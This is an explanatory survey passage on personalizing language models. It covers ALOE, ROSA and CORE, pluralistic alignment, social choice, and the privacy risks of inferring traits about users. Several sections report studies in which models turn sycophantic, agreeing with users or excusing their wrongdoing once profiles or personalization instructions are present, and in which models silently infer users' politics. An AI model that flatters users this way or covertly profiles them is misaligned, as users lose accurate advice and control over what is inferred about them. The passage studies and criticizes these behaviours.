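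Small models may need training before they can write a useful profile. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) built a dataset around 50 famous people, using GPT-4 to choose the answers each person would probably prefer. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, read some of these choices and described the person behind them. The descriptions' word overlap with a reference profile was 0.23 for the right person and 0.22 for a random one, so they contained almost nothing specific to that person. GPT-4 did only a little better, at 0.29 and 0.26. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, and Tang and colleagues still found that adding inferred preferences to the prompt made personalization effective, especially on topics where people disagree.

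*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) describes two other benchmarks that make inference harder. In PersonaMem-v2, users reveal preferences mostly by implication over long histories, while in CUPID, preferences depend on the context. The paper's own simulator, PersonaGym, adds spelling mistakes, vague requests and inconsistent feedback. These are among the difficulties missing from ALOE, whose users are cooperative.

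### Updating the weights during a conversation

ROSA doesn't write a profile. After each reply it receives a reward $r_k$, calculates how likely that reply should have been, and adjusts a small number of weights to move the model towards that target. For the reply $y_k$ that the model has just given in context $x$, the target is

$$\pi_k^*(y_k \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\,\pi_{k-1}(y_k \mid x)\,e^{r_k/\beta}$$

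where $\pi_{k-1}$ is the model before the update, $\beta$ controls the size of the change and $Z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. On ALOE, Wei and colleagues convert the judge's score $s$ into a reward with $r=(s-3)/2$. A 5 makes the reply more likely, a 1 makes it less likely, and a 3 changes nothing. The model will hardly ever need the same reply again, so the update helps only if similar replies depend on the same weights. The weights return to their original values before the next persona.

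Qwen3-8B had a mean AL of 4.40 with ROSA and 3.78 without it. Both versions started at 2.93 because ROSA changes nothing before the first reply, so the whole gain comes from adaptation during the conversation. At turn 4 the scores were 4.33 with ROSA and 3.21 without it. By turn 10 the untrained model had reached 4.70 without ROSA, and ROSA added 0.29 of the remaining 0.30 points. As with Qwen2 in the original experiments, scores in late turns are too close to the maximum to distinguish a good method from an excellent one.

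A larger problem is that GPT-5.6 supplies both the rewards and the final scores. It is given the persona, so its rewards pass information about the user to the model being tested. If a reply about galleries earns a 5 and one about football earns a 2, the model gets a hint about the user's interests that the user never gave. The version without ROSA doesn't get these hints. In ordinary use, people would have to rate every reply, or another model would have to estimate their satisfaction from their next message.

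The model may also be adapting to the judge's general preferences. A few rewards could teach it to be brief and lively, which would help with any persona. Keeping the adapted weights and starting a conversation with a new persona would test this. If the first reply scored well above 2.93, much of the adaptation would be generic.

### When preferences change

Zhao and colleagues also changed the user's profile at turn 6, instead of keeping it fixed for the whole conversation. DPO's score fell from 71.62 to 25.68 and recovered little, while RLPA scored 70.27 at that turn and 82.43 by turn 9. DPO had learned from conversations with fixed personas, so it had no examples of preferences changing. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, since DPO also declined after peaking around turn 5 on a separate set of personas that didn't change. But the new preferences probably caused most of it, because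 the score fell 46 points in a single turn.

A model that adapts this readily could also adapt when it shouldn't. CORE addresses this by separating what the latest message suggests from what the stored profile contains. Suppose the profile lists the painter as a vegetarian. If the painter writes "I eat meat again now, and I'm not going back", CORE commits the change. If the message is "I had a burger yesterday, maybe I'm done with all this", CORE defers because the remark is relevant but unresolved. The profile stays as it is, and the model may ask about it. If the painter asks how to grill a steak for a visiting brother, CORE ignores the question when updating the profile, because it concerns one dinner and the brother's taste.

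For each slot, CORE stores a probability $b_t(v)$ for every possible value $v$ and updates it by

$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\,e^{g_t\Delta_t(v)}$$

Here $\Delta_t(v)$ is how strongly the latest message supports that value, and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the update. Unless CORE commits, $g_t$ is zero and there is no update. Without this gate, weak evidence adds up. If the profile gives 9 to 1 odds that the painter is a vegetarian, and each stray remark about meat lowers the log-odds by 0.5, five remarks are enough to outweigh the profile, even if the painter's diet never changed.

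Llama-3.2-3B scored 82.94 on ALOE when trained with CORE, 75.84 with RLPA and 64.32 with DPO. Without this training, it scored 21.99, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.26, higher than the 3B model trained with RLPA. Much of the test therefore seems to measure general conversational ability.

CORE's gate should matter more on PERSIST, a benchmark from the same paper. Each dialogue establishes a preference, adds ambiguous remarks, and then pressures the model to abandon the preference, for example by appealing to authority or urgency. CORE kept to the established preference in 80.8% of cases and RLPA in 71.9%. CORE still accepted explicit, lasting reversals on the turn they appeared and tentative ones once the user confirmed them.

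CORE also trains on extra labels for the user's state and for when to update it, which could explain part of its advantage. To check this, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested a model on PERSIST that had the extra labels but no stored beliefs. It scored 79.4 on alignment, about halfway between plain SFT at 76.2 and CORE at 82.9. The labels therefore explain a substantial part of CORE's gain over SFT, and the stored beliefs and gate plausibly explain much of the rest.

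Trained evaluators found the same pattern when they compared conversations from CORE and RLPA. Where the evidence about the user conflicted, they preferred CORE in 24 of 32 pairs and RLPA in 4. In ordinary conversations, where the user revealed preferences over time as in ALOE, they preferred CORE in 18 pairs and RLPA in 10, with 4 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

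## Should a model serve the individual user or shared standards?

ALOE and the methods that followed it reward a model for suiting the person it is talking to. Most chatbot training instead rewards replies that annotators generally prefer, or that follow a developer's rules for all users. Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior should depend on the individual user and how much on shared standards, and the answer probably differs between jokes, facts and political opinions.

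### What ALOE asks a model to satisfy

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between adapting a model to a user's values, to their communication preferences (such as length or formality), and to knowledge about them. ALOE covers communication and knowledge. The prompts that generated its personas include no request for moral or political views, so the experiments test what a model talks about and in what tone. They provide almost no evidence on whether a socialist and a libertarian should get different accounts of rent control.

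Wu and colleagues also argue that models should accommodate minority groups, but their main score can't show whether a model does, because it averages over 100 personas. A model that scored 4.9 with 90 personas and 2.0 with the other ten would average 4.61, close to trained OLMo's 4.65. A method that aims to serve individual users can therefore look successful while consistently failing a few of them.

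Nobody in the data states a preference, so GPT-4o infers preferences from the persona. In the illustration by Wu and colleagues, a lively user gets emojis, an artist gets tips about exhibitions and a parent gets a question about her daughter. These inferences are reasonable on average but wrong for many people, such as a painter who wants to talk about something other than painting. Pairing profiles with personalities at random keeps GPT-4o from making every artist moody, but it doesn't change what GPT-4o assumes a moody artist wants. In a sense, then, ALOE's individual target comes from a shared rule, because GPT-4o applies the same assumptions to everyone who fits a description.

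### ALOE among the forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and perspectives differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
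- A steerably pluralistic model receives a question $x$ together with an attribute $a$, such as a value or a culture, and its answer $\mathcal{M}(x,a)$ faithfully reflects that attribute.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as some chosen population does.

If a user asked whether eating meat is wrong, an Overton model would lay out the main positions. A steerable model told to reason as a utilitarian would give a utilitarian answer. If a distributional model were asked a thousand times, it would answer "yes" about as often as the population would.

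ALOE is closest to the steerable form, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalization in general there too. But the user or developer of a steerable model supplies $a$, whereas a model trained with ALOE has to estimate it from the conversation $h$, so its answer is more like $\mathcal{M}(x,\hat a(h))$. This makes mistakes harder to notice. A user who asks for a utilitarian answer and gets a Kantian one can object, but may never find out that a model inferred they were impatient and left out half the explanation.

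Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering towards broadly defined attributes can stereotype people and flatten their views. ALOE's personas are much more detailed than labels like "conservative" or "Brazilian", but a model learns about them only gradually, and the first message may reveal little more than the user's job and mood. In the original experiments, the first reply improved about as much as the tenth, so some of that early gain could come from stereotypes that GPT-4o shares.

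### The case for individual targets

People often have different preferences that don't need to be reconciled. If one user likes two-line answers and another likes two pages, neither is mistaken, and a model can serve one without harming the other. Training on pooled preferences still favors one of them, sometimes based on data from very few people. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and note that five contractors supplied half the data in one OpenAI project, and roughly 20 workers supplied 80% in one Anthropic project.

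*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) makes what is probably the strongest argument for individual targets, which is that a shared default already contains somebody's preferences. For example, OpenAI's WebGPT answered "what does a wedding look like?" mainly with Western and American references. A personalized model could give a better answer to someone planning a wedding in Lagos without giving a worse one to someone in Ohio. It could also adapt to dialects and disabilities that a default serves badly.

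One reply is that a narrow pool of annotators is as much a reason to widen the pool as to personalize. Another, from Kirk and colleagues themselves, is that adapting a model takes effort from the user. The people the default fits worst have to correct it most, so personalization can't fully make up for a bad default. Kirk and colleagues also don't claim that users would, on reflection, endorse everything a personalized model does for them.

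### The case for shared standards

Some parts of a good answer don't depend on who is asking. Two drugs that are dangerous together are dangerous whatever the user's personality. Other answers affect people outside the conversation. A user who wants help humiliating a colleague has a clear preference, but ALOE's objective has no term for the colleague's interests. And when millions of people use the same system, the people it affects have some claim to a say in its rules.

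In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, which studies methods for combining conflicting judgments. Their reason is that developers already combine such judgments, mostly without choosing a method. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberate choice to produce fairer systems, more accurate feedback on factual questions and broader public acceptance.

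They show how much the method matters with an example of 23 voters and three options, which here could be three possible replies.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). It drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins. Ordinary reward models implicitly use the Borda count, so they would favor C.

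The example supports choosing a method openly, but it also weakens the idea that there is one collective preference to discover. Whichever reply wins, over half of these voters would have preferred another. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that splitting up can be better, as when friends who can't agree on a restaurant go to different ones. For AI, this could mean a system for each community or, at the extreme, for each user. They object that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and that AIs with different goals may conflict. These objections are serious for a system that allocates benefits or negotiates contracts, but they are weak reasons to deny the painter emojis.

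*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are a poor target even for a single user. People's preferences change, differ between contexts and adapt to bad circumstances, and a system that optimizes for current preferences may manipulate them. The paper proposes training a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant wouldn't assume that a preference in one setting carries over to another. It would put a person's values ahead of a passing request, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and respect other people's interests. It would still learn what each user likes, but as information to use in helping them.

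On this view, most preference training already has a shared target, because annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. ALOE has one too, since GPT-4o's preferred replies reflect a standard of being "tailored to the user", though this is much narrower than being a good assistant.

It is hard to say who should decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to society, which brings back the problem of combining conflicting judgments. People may agree more easily on a rule against manipulating users than on abortion, but they will still disagree about whether questioning an adult's plan to quit a job is considerate or patronizing. A majority can also set bad standards. If most annotators don't notice certain insults to a minority, for example, a model trained on their judgments will probably repeat those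 insults. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight in such cases to the people most affected.

### When pleasing the user is a disservice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. ALOE gives some reason to worry about it, because its judge scores style, relevance and engagement but not accuracy, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether their training makes models agree with false claims. Two experiments measured how information about the user affects a model's behavior.

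In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum whose users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

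| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. How accurately a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. ALOE's preferred replies also come from a list of traits and an instruction to tailor the reply. If that combination made GPT-4o more agreeable, the trained models may have learned to be agreeable even without the instruction.

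Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages. Each message contained a claim and was written to tempt the model to agree with a particular synthetic persona. The grader had notes on whether each claim deserved agreement, so agreeing with a true claim didn't count against a model. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the persona just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and was about the same whether the stakes were medium or high.

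A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Conversations that revealed a persona, with no profile, raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points. That condition is closest to ALOE, where the model learns about the user only from the conversation, so the risk from context alone may be fairly small.

It remains unclear how much the user's particular traits matter. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), most instances of sycophancy came from queries that triggered it with most of the personas, and only 5.5% came from queries that triggered it with a quarter of them or fewer. This suggests that models generally become more agreeable whenever a profile is present. Mismatched profiles had only a weak effect in the other experiment, which suggests that traits do matter,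 but this may be because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for one persona.

They also tested training, which is closer to what ALOE does. They picked 20 pleasant-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each. The criteria for supportiveness, for instance, rewarded replies that "validate their views". Llama 3.2 3B models trained to maximize their scores on these criteria agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models trained on opposite criteria. The gap is small, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But all 20 selected values raised the rate relative to their opposites, even though the prompt for writing the criteria didn't mention sycophancy.

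Some mirroring is harmless, such as a cheerful reply to a cheerful message from the painter. It becomes harmful when the model's verdict changes along with its tone. Asking the same question as several personas and comparing the verdicts would be a fairly direct test.

### Guessing without telling the user

ALOE trains models to infer what users are like without telling them. Kirk and colleagues argue that learning about users implicitly makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely, and that it sorts people into categories without their consent. ALOE stores nothing after a conversation, so it poses less of a privacy risk than a system with a permanent memory, but ordinary conversations can still reveal a lot. Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess students' politics from two weeks of their queries, many of them about coursework, food or code. By the students' ratings, GPT 4.1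 Mini understood 71% of them somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 understood 45%.

Users can't rely on a model's replies to show how their profile affects it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were sycophantic even though their replies showed relatively little explicit influence from the profile.

One remedy is a profile that users can inspect and correct. Jain and colleagues suggest displaying it at the top of the chat, marking which details influenced each reply, and letting users choose how much personalization they want. This approach suits methods that keep a written profile. A model trained with ALOE could list its guesses about the user on request, but the list would not necessarily match what shaped its replies.

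The other remedy is to ask the user, as PersonalAgent does when its profile doesn't cover a request. The CORE method of Zhang and colleagues also includes a separate decision about whether to answer or seek clarification, though good clarification makes up only 10% of its task reward, the smallest of four parts. Questions take up the user's time, so a model shouldn't ask about everything. It can guess whether someone likes emojis, because a wrong guess does almost no harm, but it should ask before relying on a guess about someone's health or money.

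### Personalizing within shared bounds

A model can serve individual users within limits set by shared standards. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which no lower tier can override a higher one. The law comes first and rules out material such as incitement to genocide. Developers come second and set their own limits, though they may disagree about issues such as whether to allow a model with far-left or far-right views. Users decide the rest, including style and reading level. Sorensen and colleagues likewise favor customization within guardrails.

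These tiers deal mainly with what a model may produce at all. Many bad answers are legal and break no content policy, so there also has to be a limit on which parts of a reply may vary with the user.

Suppose an impulsive, enthusiastic user writes, with several exclamation marks, that they are about to put all their savings into one stock. The tone and length of the reply can vary freely. This user might get three lively sentences, while a methodical user might get a table.

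A model should give cheerful and gloomy users the same facts about putting savings into a single stock, because both need them equally. The company can fail and wipe out the whole investment, and spreading the money across many companies greatly reduces that risk. If $40,000 is in the stock and it falls by 60%, $16,000 is left, and the stock then has to rise by 150% to recover the loss.

The model can vary its advice with the user's circumstances, but not with their mood. Losing $300 is a nuisance for a student with no debts, while losing a house deposit could set a family back for years. The model should ask about circumstances such as debts and children, since it can't infer them from exclamation marks.

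It is hard to decide how the model should respond to the user's impulsiveness. "Love the confidence, go for it!" could do well on all three of the ALOE judge's criteria. A good assistant, in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense, might instead respond to the same trait by suggesting that the user wait a week. But that could be patronizing if the model has mistaken an experienced investor in a good mood for an impulsive one. A safer rule is to give the warning to anyone with this plan, let personality affect only the wording, and leave the user free to buy the stock.

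ALOE's data could help enforce such a rule, because each rejected reply answers the same message as the preferred one but without any information about the persona. A check could compare the two replies and discard the pair if the preferred one drops a warning or changes a fact and nothing in the user's circumstances justifies the change.
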